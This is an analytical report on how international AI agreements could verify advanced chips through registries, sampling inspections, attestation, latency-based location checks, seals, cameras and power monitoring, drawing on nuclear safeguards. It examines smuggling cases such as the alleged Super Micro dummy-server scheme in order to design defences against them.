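The most detailed chip-accounting design based on nuclear practice is in an appendix to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker imagines a treaty under which states declare the location, identifier and specifications of each of their most advanced AI chips to an international organisation, along with the machines that make the chips. Data-centre chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and facilities that destroy old chips, or in transit between these for a limited time. Keeping a chip anywhere else would violate the treaty whatever the owner intended, just as the IAEA can find diversion without proving a weapons purpose.

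Baker then works through the ways in which a state could keep chips off the books:

| Way of cheating | Checks in Baker's design |
|---|---|
| Under-reporting a factory's output | Instruments on the chip-making machines; records of materials bought; continuous checks at the factory's exits |
| Hiding machines or a whole factory | Inspections of declared factories; suppliers' sales records; satellite images |
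| Removing chips from a data centre or store | Random checks of listed chips; cameras |
| Diverting chips in transit | Cameras on the shipment; checks soon after arrival |
| Falsely reporting chips as destroyed | Inspectors or cameras at the destruction; alternatively, storage until the chips are obsolete |
| Keeping unlisted chips in a declared data centre | Counts in server rooms; checks of selected identifiers; searches of rooms that should contain no chips |

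He also borrows the IAEA's method for dealing with operators who shuffle material between sites. A data centre would have to keep each chip for a minimum period before shipping it elsewhere, so that it could not claim every missing chip had just been shipped. Inspectors would watch the exits during a visit in case staff moved chips out of a room before they could be counted.

Baker tentatively considers such a system highly reliable, because a state would have to evade at least five kinds of check to use many chips at undeclared places. He bases this on the record of similar methods in nuclear arms control. Nobody had tried them on chips, and he presents the design to show that such a system is feasible, not to recommend it.

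Shavit, writing at the same time, focused on how a registry could help verify rules on training, the computation that produces an AI model. He proposed that governments monitor the factories that make advanced chips. There were fewer than two dozen such factories in 2023. Each silicon wafer would then pass from one holder to the next until the finished chip reached its owner. If anything disappeared on the way, whoever held it last would be responsible.

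Inspectors would use the resulting directory to draw random samples of chips. They would check that each chip was where its owner said, that nobody had tampered with it, and what it had been doing. For the last check, the chip's built-in software would record a fingerprint of part of the model in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days. The owner would have to match every fingerprint to a declared training run. This would give inspectors a physical trace to compare with the owner's declaration, something like the isotopic evidence that exposed North Korea's first plutonium declaration. Shavit acknowledges that how to prove a declared run produced a fingerprint is an unsolved research problem, though the directory does not depend on solving it. Chips used for other scientific work would also have to be exempt at first.

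More recent proposals start with the directory. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a registry the first phase of an agreement between states. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers, and each advanced chip could later receive its own digital or physical identifier. Under Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), owners and data-centre operators would be responsible for reporting instead, and would update the entry at every sale. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set this up in less than a year. They also suggest a separate register of data centres that draw more than 1 megawatt (MW), enough for roughly 1,000 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip. Inspectors would then know which buildings to visit even if the list of chips was incomplete.

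*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes adding each chip's declared purpose to the record. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that chips are harder to track than many other controlled goods because factories make millions a year, people can easily carry them, and they have many civilian uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares a chip registry with nuclear material accountancy and rates it as feasible in the near term, with some engineering but no fundamental research. Ansari expects on-chip meters and proofs of training, which treaties would need most, to take years to develop.

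### A significant quantity for chips

The IAEA can plan its inspections around 8 kg of plutonium because physics sets a rough minimum on how much a bomb needs. Chips have no such minimum. A weapon uses up its plutonium, but a chip can go on computing for years, so a small number of chips can eventually do the same work as a large number. A threshold for chips therefore has to combine quantity with time.

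Proposals usually begin with the total number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Shavit credits an H100 with about 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day. Dividing the first figure by the last gives the number of chip-days:

10^25 ÷ (8.64 × 10^19) ≈ 116,000 H100-days

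A thousand H100s could do this in 116 days, and 10,000 could do it in about 12. These times assume that every chip works at full speed throughout, so real training runs take longer.

The proposals disagree widely about at what scale monitoring should begin. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several drafts from 2025. An agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, the number that fits in two ordinary AI servers. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, sets its licensing threshold at 10^17 operations a second, or about 100 H100s, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets it at 10^18, or about 1,000.

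The other limits in the same draft help explain the figure of 16. The draft would monitor training from 10^22 operations and forbid it above 10^24. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower limit in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, limit their 2025 study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. This leaves small users alone but means accepting that some training will go unchecked.

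Rules on inference, the use of finished models, would need even lower thresholds. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inference takes relatively few chips, so a verifier would have to monitor virtually all the relevant clusters to have high confidence.

A threshold also needs a unit that allows for different chip models. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, which it calculates by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Epoch AI's *FAQ* counts Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100s, so roughly 435 of them would make up 1,000 H100-equivalents. The IAEA similarly counts the uranium-235 in a stock instead of its total weight. Inspectors would still count physical chips, but the registry would need to record each chip's model so that they could tell whether a missing group crossed the threshold.

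#### Why the threshold would fall

Developers keep finding ways to train models with fewer operations. If a dangerous model takes 10^25 operations to train today, a later developer may be able to build an equally capable one with far fewer. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an agreement would have to keep lowering its threshold to cover the same capabilities. A given threshold is also getting harder to enforce. Faster chips fit the same computing power into smaller rooms, and new training methods need less communication between chips, so the chips no longer have to be in one building.

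As an illustration, if the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a threshold of 1,000 chips would fall to 125 after three years. If chips also doubled in speed over that time, about 63 new ones would be enough. The significant quantity for plutonium has not fallen in this way, because it depends on the properties of the metal.

Shavit argues that the training runs that most concern society may be those at the frontier, which should remain easy to detect because developers use as many chips as they can get. This holds if the danger comes from models that are more capable than any before them. But if a fixed level of capability is dangerous, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon, the number of chips needed to reach it will keep shrinking after the frontier has moved on.

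### How many chips to check

The choice of threshold largely determines how much work inspectors would have. The sampling formula that the IAEA uses for containers of plutonium applies equally to chips. For a site with 100,000 declared chips, it gives these results:

| H100s missing | Minimum time for them to do 10^25 operations | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
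| 10,000 | 12 days | 24 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 116 days | 230 | 70 |
| 100 | 3.2 years | 2,277 | 691 |
| 16 | 20 years | 13,404 | 4,240 |

In the plutonium store described earlier, inspectors needed 176 checks for a 90% chance of detecting that four of the 400 containers were missing. If the state takes 1,000 of the site's 100,000 chips, the same 1% of the items are missing, but 230 checks are enough because inspectors can find any one of 1,000 gaps instead of any one of four. As a rule of thumb, the share of the stock they must check for a 90% chance of detection is about 2.3 divided by the number of missing items. That share is 0.23% if 1,000 chips are missing and more than 13% if 16 are missing.

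Checking the same share of chips also works if the state spreads its removals over many sites. If the world had 20 million declared chips, checking 0.23% of the chips at every site would take about 46,000 checks per round. Inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding at least one gap whether the 1,000 missing chips came from one data centre or 200. With a threshold of 16 missing chips instead of 1,000, a round would take about 2.7 million checks.

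Shavit assumes that an inspector could examine at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners brought them to a central place. At that rate, one person could do 230 checks in about three months. The 13,404 checks needed for one round at one site would take about 13 inspectors a year. Shavit's inspectors would also read each chip's log and look for tampering. Checking only serial numbers would be faster but easier to fool.

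In his own calculation for the whole world, he assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. He then calculated how many chips inspectors would have to sample to detect a training run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. Such a run would occupy at least about 1,300 chips for a month, and about 95% of those would have recorded a fingerprint. A 90% chance of finding one requires roughly 19,000 samples a month, or 232,000 a year, which would take about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

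That total of 30 million H100-equivalents is still above recent estimates of the world's stock, so the number of chips has not yet exceeded his estimate. But a lower threshold would require more samples than he estimated, because the number of samples is inversely proportional to the size of the run. A run the size of the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take more than 7 million samples a year and over 7,000 inspectors.

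Inspectors could check some chips without travelling. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the US government pick exported chips at random by serial number and ask their owners to send them to the nearest American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips were in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so removing a few more would cause little disruption, and the government could lend replacements. Embassy and consulate staff would need training to recognise a chip with a false serial number.

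These calculations cover only declared chips. Iraq's accounts balanced while it ran a separate programme, and a chip registry could also balance if a government never entered some of its chips.

### The missing opening inventory

A chip agreement would need an opening inventory, like the initial report a state gives the IAEA, but manufacturers sold millions of chips before any registry existed. Without an agreed opening inventory, inspectors could confirm that a site had lost no chips since their last visit, but not that the first list was complete.

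The best public substitute is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, an estimate of who holds the world's leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use it to see how much of the stock investigators could trace:

| Part of the estimated stock | Millions of chips |
|---|---|
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China, without a named company | 1.12 |
| Other owners, some known and some unknown | 3.36 |
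| Total | 20.2 |

About 78% of the stock therefore has a named corporate owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The 20.2 million figure is given as a number of chips, but it probably means H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a correction of about 1 million H100-equivalents in April 2026 and puts this at around 5% of the total, which implies a total near 20 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors using a registry cannot count equivalents directly, so they would first need to know how many chips of each model there are.

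Epoch AI made the correction because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from its category of other owners. This error alone was about as large as the entire quantity that Koopmanschap and Barten think might stay unaccounted for, which shows how uncertain the estimates are. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the ownership estimates come mainly from industry analysts, company statements and financial disclosures, none of which is a declaration that an inspector has checked.

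A registry also needs to record where chips are and who uses them. In a separate project, Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify the buildings that house about 15% of the stock. It looked only for large sites, so a broader search would find more. For now, investigators know the owners of most chips but the locations of relatively few. They also know little about who uses the chips, since most leading AI developers rent theirs.

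A few owners could quickly fill much of this gap by declaring their chips. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and companies of that size already keep inventories. Their declarations alone would let the registry cover most of the stock, but the chips that most need finding probably belong to other owners.

Production records could provide another check. Very few companies make advanced AI chips or their specialised memory, so an inspectorate could add up what the factories had shipped and subtract what owners declared. The difference, a worldwide version of material unaccounted for, would show that chips were missing from the declarations, but not where they were. Some of the missing chips would have failed or been scrapped.

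#### Sites nobody has declared

Inspectors could also look for the hidden chips directly. Koopmanschap and Barten find that data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 MW) are still mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. The main clue is the cooling equipment. A site of that size might occupy only 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or water-cooled plant, which are unusual on such a small building.

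With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. With 100, all the equipment fits inside a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller, because there are more sites to check and more businesses with similar power use. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of other businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

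The figure of 10,000 comes largely from one test of a computer program that classified satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are weak evidence for a general limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites with methods that researchers do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not rule out that an owner could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents by disguising it, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

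A site just too small for satellites to detect easily would still be large enough to matter. With 10,000 H100s, it could perform 10^25 operations in 12 days. If that is the threshold, satellites would give little protection, because a hidden site could exceed it many times a year. If the threshold is 10^27, the same site would need more than three years to reach it, which would give inspectors much longer to receive a tip from an employee or notice a suspicious purchase.

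If the registry captured every new chip from the factory onwards, inspectors would have to solve this problem only once, for the chips that already existed when the agreement began. Shavit expected those older chips to lose importance as newer ones became faster, and the hidden share of the world's computing power would shrink. But the hidden chips that still worked would do as many operations a day as before, and better training methods would let their owners achieve more with them. Until those chips wore out, the registry could not rule out violations small enough to carry out on them.

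### Smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have bought them through intermediaries in other countries. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smuggled chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had reached China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

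The lower end of the range has the firmest evidence, since indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that were diverted or went missing. The rest of the range is a necessarily uncertain allowance for undetected smuggling.

Epoch AI says the documented smuggling cases amount to about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself, which puts the legal and domestic stock at around 1.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute a similar number, 1.12 million, to China. Their figure therefore probably excludes smuggled chips, although Epoch AI added those to its ownership data at the end of April 2026.

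In an earlier investigation, researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed quantities implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS treated the data as patchy and probably unreliable, because sellers may exaggerate and several may advertise the same chips.

Two countries' trade statistics can be compared, much as the IAEA compares shippers' and receivers' reports. China recorded $3.8 billion of computer server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap could also arise because the two customs services classify goods differently or record a different country of origin. As with a mismatch between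 two nuclear plants, the next step would be to check individual shipments, but customs totals do not identify them.

660,000 H100-equivalents are only around 3% of a world stock of about 20 million, but 660 times a threshold of 1,000 chips. They are probably scattered among many buyers, which would make a single large training run difficult. A new registry would have to persuade those buyers to declare chips they had obtained illegally, perhaps by offering an amnesty, or start with a gap of unknown size in its records.

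### What owners must record now

The law requires few of the records that such a registry would need. In the United States, exporters must file the details of a shipment electronically before it leaves, and licence applications state the quantity and the intended user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the export controls, can therefore add up what a foreign buyer has received. But these filings don't show how many chips the buyer still has, which nuclear safeguards would check by stocktaking.

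Avellar and Grunewald reported in September 2026 that the general record-keeping rule in the export regulations, section 762.2(a), does not require inventory logs. They give one exception, for Data Center Validated End Users, which are data centres that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. These data centres must keep inventory logs and report to BIS every six months. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the duty to other foreign owners and propose a central registry of chip ownership, which BIS does not yet have.

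Reporting twice a year would be slow by nuclear standards. About 630 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in six months, so an operator could in principle remove that many after one report, use them elsewhere and return them before the next. Inspectors could reduce this risk by arriving at random times, as the IAEA does, provided the logs were always up to date.

The records also become weaker with each resale. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, which pass them to a wide network of smaller resellers. Under US law, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know it plans to divert the chips, though they must not ignore warning signs. Foreign resellers are liable too, but BIS would often need another government's help to see their records. Export rules don't cover chips that American companies install in the United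 States, which probably make up a large part of the world's stock.

The United States had a broader reporting duty until January 2025, when the president revoked Executive Order 14110. The order, issued in October 2023, included reporting requirements for computing clusters above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations applies to models and relies on figures that developers calculate themselves, according to Ansari, so it does not produce a list of chips.

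Congress has considered a different approach in the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, and Avellar and Grunewald still described it as pending in September.

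## Seals, cameras and inspectors in data centres

A chip registry is only a list, and inspectors would have to compare it with the machines in each building. Avellar and Grunewald review ten ways of checking on exported chips, all of which they think governments, exporters or outside auditors could set up within about a year. Six of them concern location:

| Way of checking location | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access to the site |
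|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras, viewed remotely | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to send in a chip | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
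| Timing a chip's reply to a trusted server | Novel | High | Not invasive |

A high rating means that even a well-resourced buyer linked to a state would struggle to evade the measure. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement rather than on tests. They give a dollar cost only for the last measure.

### Sealing racks that need repairs

None of the ten measures is a seal. An inspector could easily run a fibre-optic loop through the door of a rack, the cabinet that holds a stack of servers, but technicians would break that seal whenever they opened the door to replace a chip. At the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, staff replaced about 0.45% of the AI chips a year. At that rate, technicians would break the seal on a rack of four ordinary AI servers, which holds 32 chips, about once every seven years, and a seal on the door of a hall with 10,000 chips about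 once every eight days.

Sealing each rack is therefore more practical than sealing the hall. But the 0.45% covers only replaced chips, and technicians also open racks to change cables, fans and power supplies. If this made openings ten times as frequent, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 12 a day. The IAEA's electronic seals could work at that rate, since they log every opening and plant staff can attach them. Inspectors would compare the log with the operator's repair records.

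A broken seal also matters less on a rack than on a cask of spent fuel. The IAEA seals casks because it can rarely measure the fuel again, whereas inspectors can verify a working chip's identity electronically within moments. Seals would be most useful on chips in storage or switched off, because inspectors cannot verify those electronically.

### Cameras and synthetic video

IAEA cameras work best in quiet storage areas. In a server hall, a technician removing a faulty chip looks the same as one stealing a working chip, so cameras would be more useful at the exits and in the spare-parts store. Someone carrying a server through an exit might be in view for only ten seconds, but the IAEA's newest cameras are fast enough to record that. Filming only the exits would also reveal less about the layout of the hall and its customers' equipment.

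An operator could replace a camera's live feed with a synthetic one. Avellar and Grunewald consider this a significant threat, because AI may be able to generate a convincing view of a compliant hall in real time. They recommend using cameras that hold a secret key, as the IAEA's do, and placing each camera in view of another. The IAEA's cameras are not on sale, but they found a commercial model with secure hardware. They could not confirm that it adds the time and location to its footage.

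Where fixed cameras are impractical, staff could carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. This protects against recorded video, but will do so less well as video generators get faster. Cryptographic signatures on the footage do not have this weakness, but they cannot show whether the servers in front of a genuine camera are fake.

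### The Super Micro case

Prosecutors in New York allege that smugglers used fake servers to deceive inspectors who were in the same building. On 19 March 2026 they announced charges against three men connected with Super Micro, a Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun an outside broker.

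According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to the customer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes to ship to China. None of those involved had a licence to export the servers to China.

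The customer bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, though they do not claim that all of the servers did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, $510 million would buy around 16,000 chips, enough to perform 10^25 operations in about a week. The true number was probably lower, because some of the servers contained newer and more expensive chips.

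Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, so they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang allegedly helped manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that the customer had enough data-centre space for its purchases. Prosecutors say the group stocked a rented warehouse for an August 2025 audit with non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, and staged thousands of these replicas in all.

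The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection for December 2025. Before it took place, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial-number stickers to the dummies and their boxes, and repacked everything. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether it succeeded.

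Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is still a fugitive. The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it.

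#### The test that a replica would fail

The alleged method resembles the use of dummy fuel, which nuclear inspectors guard against by measuring radiation as well as reading serial numbers. For chips, the equivalent of the radiation measurement is attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a built-in secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A replica cannot produce a valid reply because it has no key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers as a quick first check and using attestation to confirm them.

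Inspectors would have needed only a few of these tests. If every server in the warehouse was a dummy, the first test would have exposed the scheme. If only half were dummies, testing five servers at random would have given a 97% chance of finding at least one.

A more sophisticated dummy might contain a small computer that forwards the random number to the real chip in China and returns its reply. Inspectors could defeat this by disconnecting the server from every network before the test.

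A random request for a chip would probably have exposed the scheme as well, because the owner would have had at most two days to get the chip back from China. Avellar and Grunewald would require a well-known courier, which would make it harder to post the chip from another country. They suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, because each embassy or consulate that received chips would need secure storage.

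A simpler check may expose false leases. Avellar and Grunewald note that an inspector without a list of serial numbers may still notice that a building could not house the chips its owner has bought. Their own plan could also suffer from "friendly" auditors, since it relies on accredited private auditors because BIS, the US export-control agency, has too few resources. The plan would be safer if BIS chose the auditor for each inspection.

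Smugglers can also use labels to disguise real chips. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* describes a separate case in which prosecutors charged a New York man with hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Attestation would identify such a chip regardless of its label.

### Timing a chip's reply

Attestation can also help show where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends the random number over the internet and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds over fibre must come from a chip within 1,000 km. A chip in Hong Kong would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 km away.

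The method can prove that a chip is nearby but not that it is far away, because a slow network can delay the reply and an owner can delay it deliberately by routing it indirectly. The inspectorate would therefore have to treat a late or missing reply as an anomaly to investigate. An owner might also take control of one of the trusted servers, or use a private fibre line to reply unusually fast, which would make the chip seem closer than it is if inspectors had assumed ordinary internet speeds. Avellar and Grunewald describe all these tricks but still rate the method as highly effective. That rating seems too high against an adversary with a state's resources, even with their proposed remedies of more trusted servers and a registry that assigns each chip to a site.

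The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the trusted servers. Spread over a million chips, the higher server estimate comes to $12.50 per chip a year, or about 0.04% of the price of an H100.

It does not work while a chip is in a box, because the chip needs power and a network connection to reply. The alleged Super Micro scheme took place in this gap, after delivery and before any installation. A deadline for each chip's first reply would shorten the gap. A customer that had bought servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars and connected none of them would soon have had to explain why.

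#### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia launched a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses data from the servers and communication delays to assess where chips are. Installation was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neocloud" providers (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install it. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips physically after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for customers that refuse.

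The requirement applies only to neoclouds, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, also runs the check. A government that distrusted the United States would have reason to doubt the results. Nvidia could let that government check the chips' signatures itself, as the IAEA can check the signatures on its camera pictures, but the government would also need assurance that nobody had copied the secret keys during manufacture.

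The Chip Security Act would give location checks a legal basis. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the act in the annual defence bill. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with the talks. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

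The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. An earlier draft, described in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), allowed inspections, sworn statements by companies, or automatic signals from the chips. These methods differ greatly in strength, so how much the law achieves will depend on which ones the Commerce Department accepts. For example, the group in the Super Micro case allegedly forged leases and customer records, and a false sworn statement would have been no harder to produce.

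The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored it, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm the remark. Nvidia has since made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, which weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, though the evasions remain possible.

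### Breaking a rule without moving a chip

A chip could pass all these checks while doing forbidden work. To use stored plutonium in a weapon, a state has to remove it from the store, which a seal or camera can detect. A chip, however, receives its work through a network cable, so its rack can stay sealed and its replies can arrive on time whether it is answering customers' questions or training a banned model.

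The person using the chips can also be in another country. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes how Chinese companies rent computing power from foreign data centres instead of buying restricted chips, so the chips they use never leave their authorised location. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals.

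The IAEA uses power monitors at research reactors to put an upper limit on how much plutonium an operator could have made in secret. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a meter on its power supply or cooling water could similarly put an upper limit on how much computing it had done.

For chips, this limit would often be too high to be useful. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW, or 88 gigawatt-hours over a year. Performing 10^25 operations at full speed would take the site about 12 days and 2.8 gigawatt-hours, or 3% of the year's total. A data centre could do this forbidden training and serve customers for the rest of the year, and its power use might hardly change, whereas a reactor that exceeds its declared power visibly breaks its declaration.

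Auditors could instead look at what each customer has used. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers calculate this from their records:

Operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds in use

For example, 1,000 H100s working at 40% of their peak for 30 days would perform about 1.04 × 10^24 operations, just above the 10^24 at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. If the provider assumed 40% without measuring it and the customer had achieved 50%, the provider would underestimate the total by a fifth. A customer could also split the work between several providers, so the providers would have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

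Avellar and Grunewald rate such audits as moderately effective. They give a low rating to their other check on use, which compares a customer's declared purpose with its line of business, because a front company could easily pass it. All three measures they give a high rating are checks on location.

### Continuous checks on use

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement between the United States, China and other states that would rely on human inspectors at first. The inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips, which the researchers think is probably necessary for robust checks on how the chips are used. Inspectors would first determine whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would later take over some of this work.

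Keeping an inspector on duty around the clock at every data centre above 10 MW would take far more people than the IAEA has. Each post requires about five people, so the world's estimated 335 to 1,325 such sites would need roughly 1,700 to 6,600 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. The number needed could be lower, because many of those sites may contain few AI chips and the draft would gather chips into fewer places. However, a single inspector could not follow what thousands of chips were doing without automatic instruments.

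#### Slower links between chips

Restricting the connections between groups of chips could reduce the monitoring needed. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, while many finished models can run on a small group of chips. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within each group but only slow ones between groups.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) would require each group to send roughly 200 gigabytes of results after every step. That would take 4 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits a second and about 27 minutes over a link of 1 gigabit a second. Over 10,000 steps, the slower link would add roughly 185 days, though it could still carry text to and from thousands of users.

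Seals and cameras are well suited to this task. Inspectors could trace the cables, seal the unused ports and look for new connections on later visits. They would also have to check the network equipment's settings, since an operator might be able to raise a speed limit in software.

But with some newer training methods, groups exchange results much less often. If the groups in the example did so only once every 500 steps, the slow link would add just 9 hours. Developers also train models by having them make many attempts at a problem and reinforcing the successful ones. Much of that work is running the model, which small groups can do separately. Limits on links are therefore likely to become less effective as training methods improve.

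#### Verified power-off

If an agreement required some chips to be shut down, inspectors could verify this without knowing what the chips had been computing. They could confirm that the operator had cut the power, then seal the switches and install meters and cameras. A chip without power can't be used to break the agreement until somebody moves or reconnects it, and seals and cameras can detect both.

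Monitoring a shut-down data hall would resemble monitoring the North Korean freeze of 1994 to 2002, when no normal activity could hide a violation. Sixteen H100s, the threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues, use about 16 kW. That is 0.16% of the load in a working 10 MW hall and would be easy to miss, but a meter would register it at once in a hall that should be using almost nothing.

Switched-off chips could do harm much sooner than North Korea's fuel rods, which the country said took about six months to reprocess. A state with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in little more than a day, so other governments would have very little time to respond even if the alarm reached them immediately. Inspectors could gain some time by having the operator remove the chips and store them elsewhere under seal.

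Keeping chips powered off is also expensive for their owner. At the price given by Scher and colleagues, 10,000 H100s cost about $312 million. If they have a useful life of five years, each year without power wastes about $62 million, so the method seems more plausible for surplus or disputed chips than for a company's whole stock.

Foster has announced a bill for 2027 that could have a similar effect without inspectors on site. Infobae reports that it would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and that each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. The Chip Security Act would not disable smuggled chips. A licence system could, if chips did not work without a valid licence, but it would not show what a licensed chip was doing.

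### Secrecy, cost and untested methods

Developers have good reason to worry about inspectors near their chips, because the parameters of an advanced model are among its owner's most valuable secrets and are in the chips' memory whenever the model runs. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, but they think an unrestrained race to superintelligence is the greater danger. A government that does not share this view would have less reason to accept the risk of leaks.

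The risk depends heavily on the method. Timing a reply requires no access to the building, and inspectors can check meters, cables and seals without reading any data. Nuclear operators had similar fears in 1970, and the IAEA addressed many of them by limiting where inspectors could go and what they could ask for. Such limits would work less well for checks on how chips are used, because inspectors may need to see what is running on a chip to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

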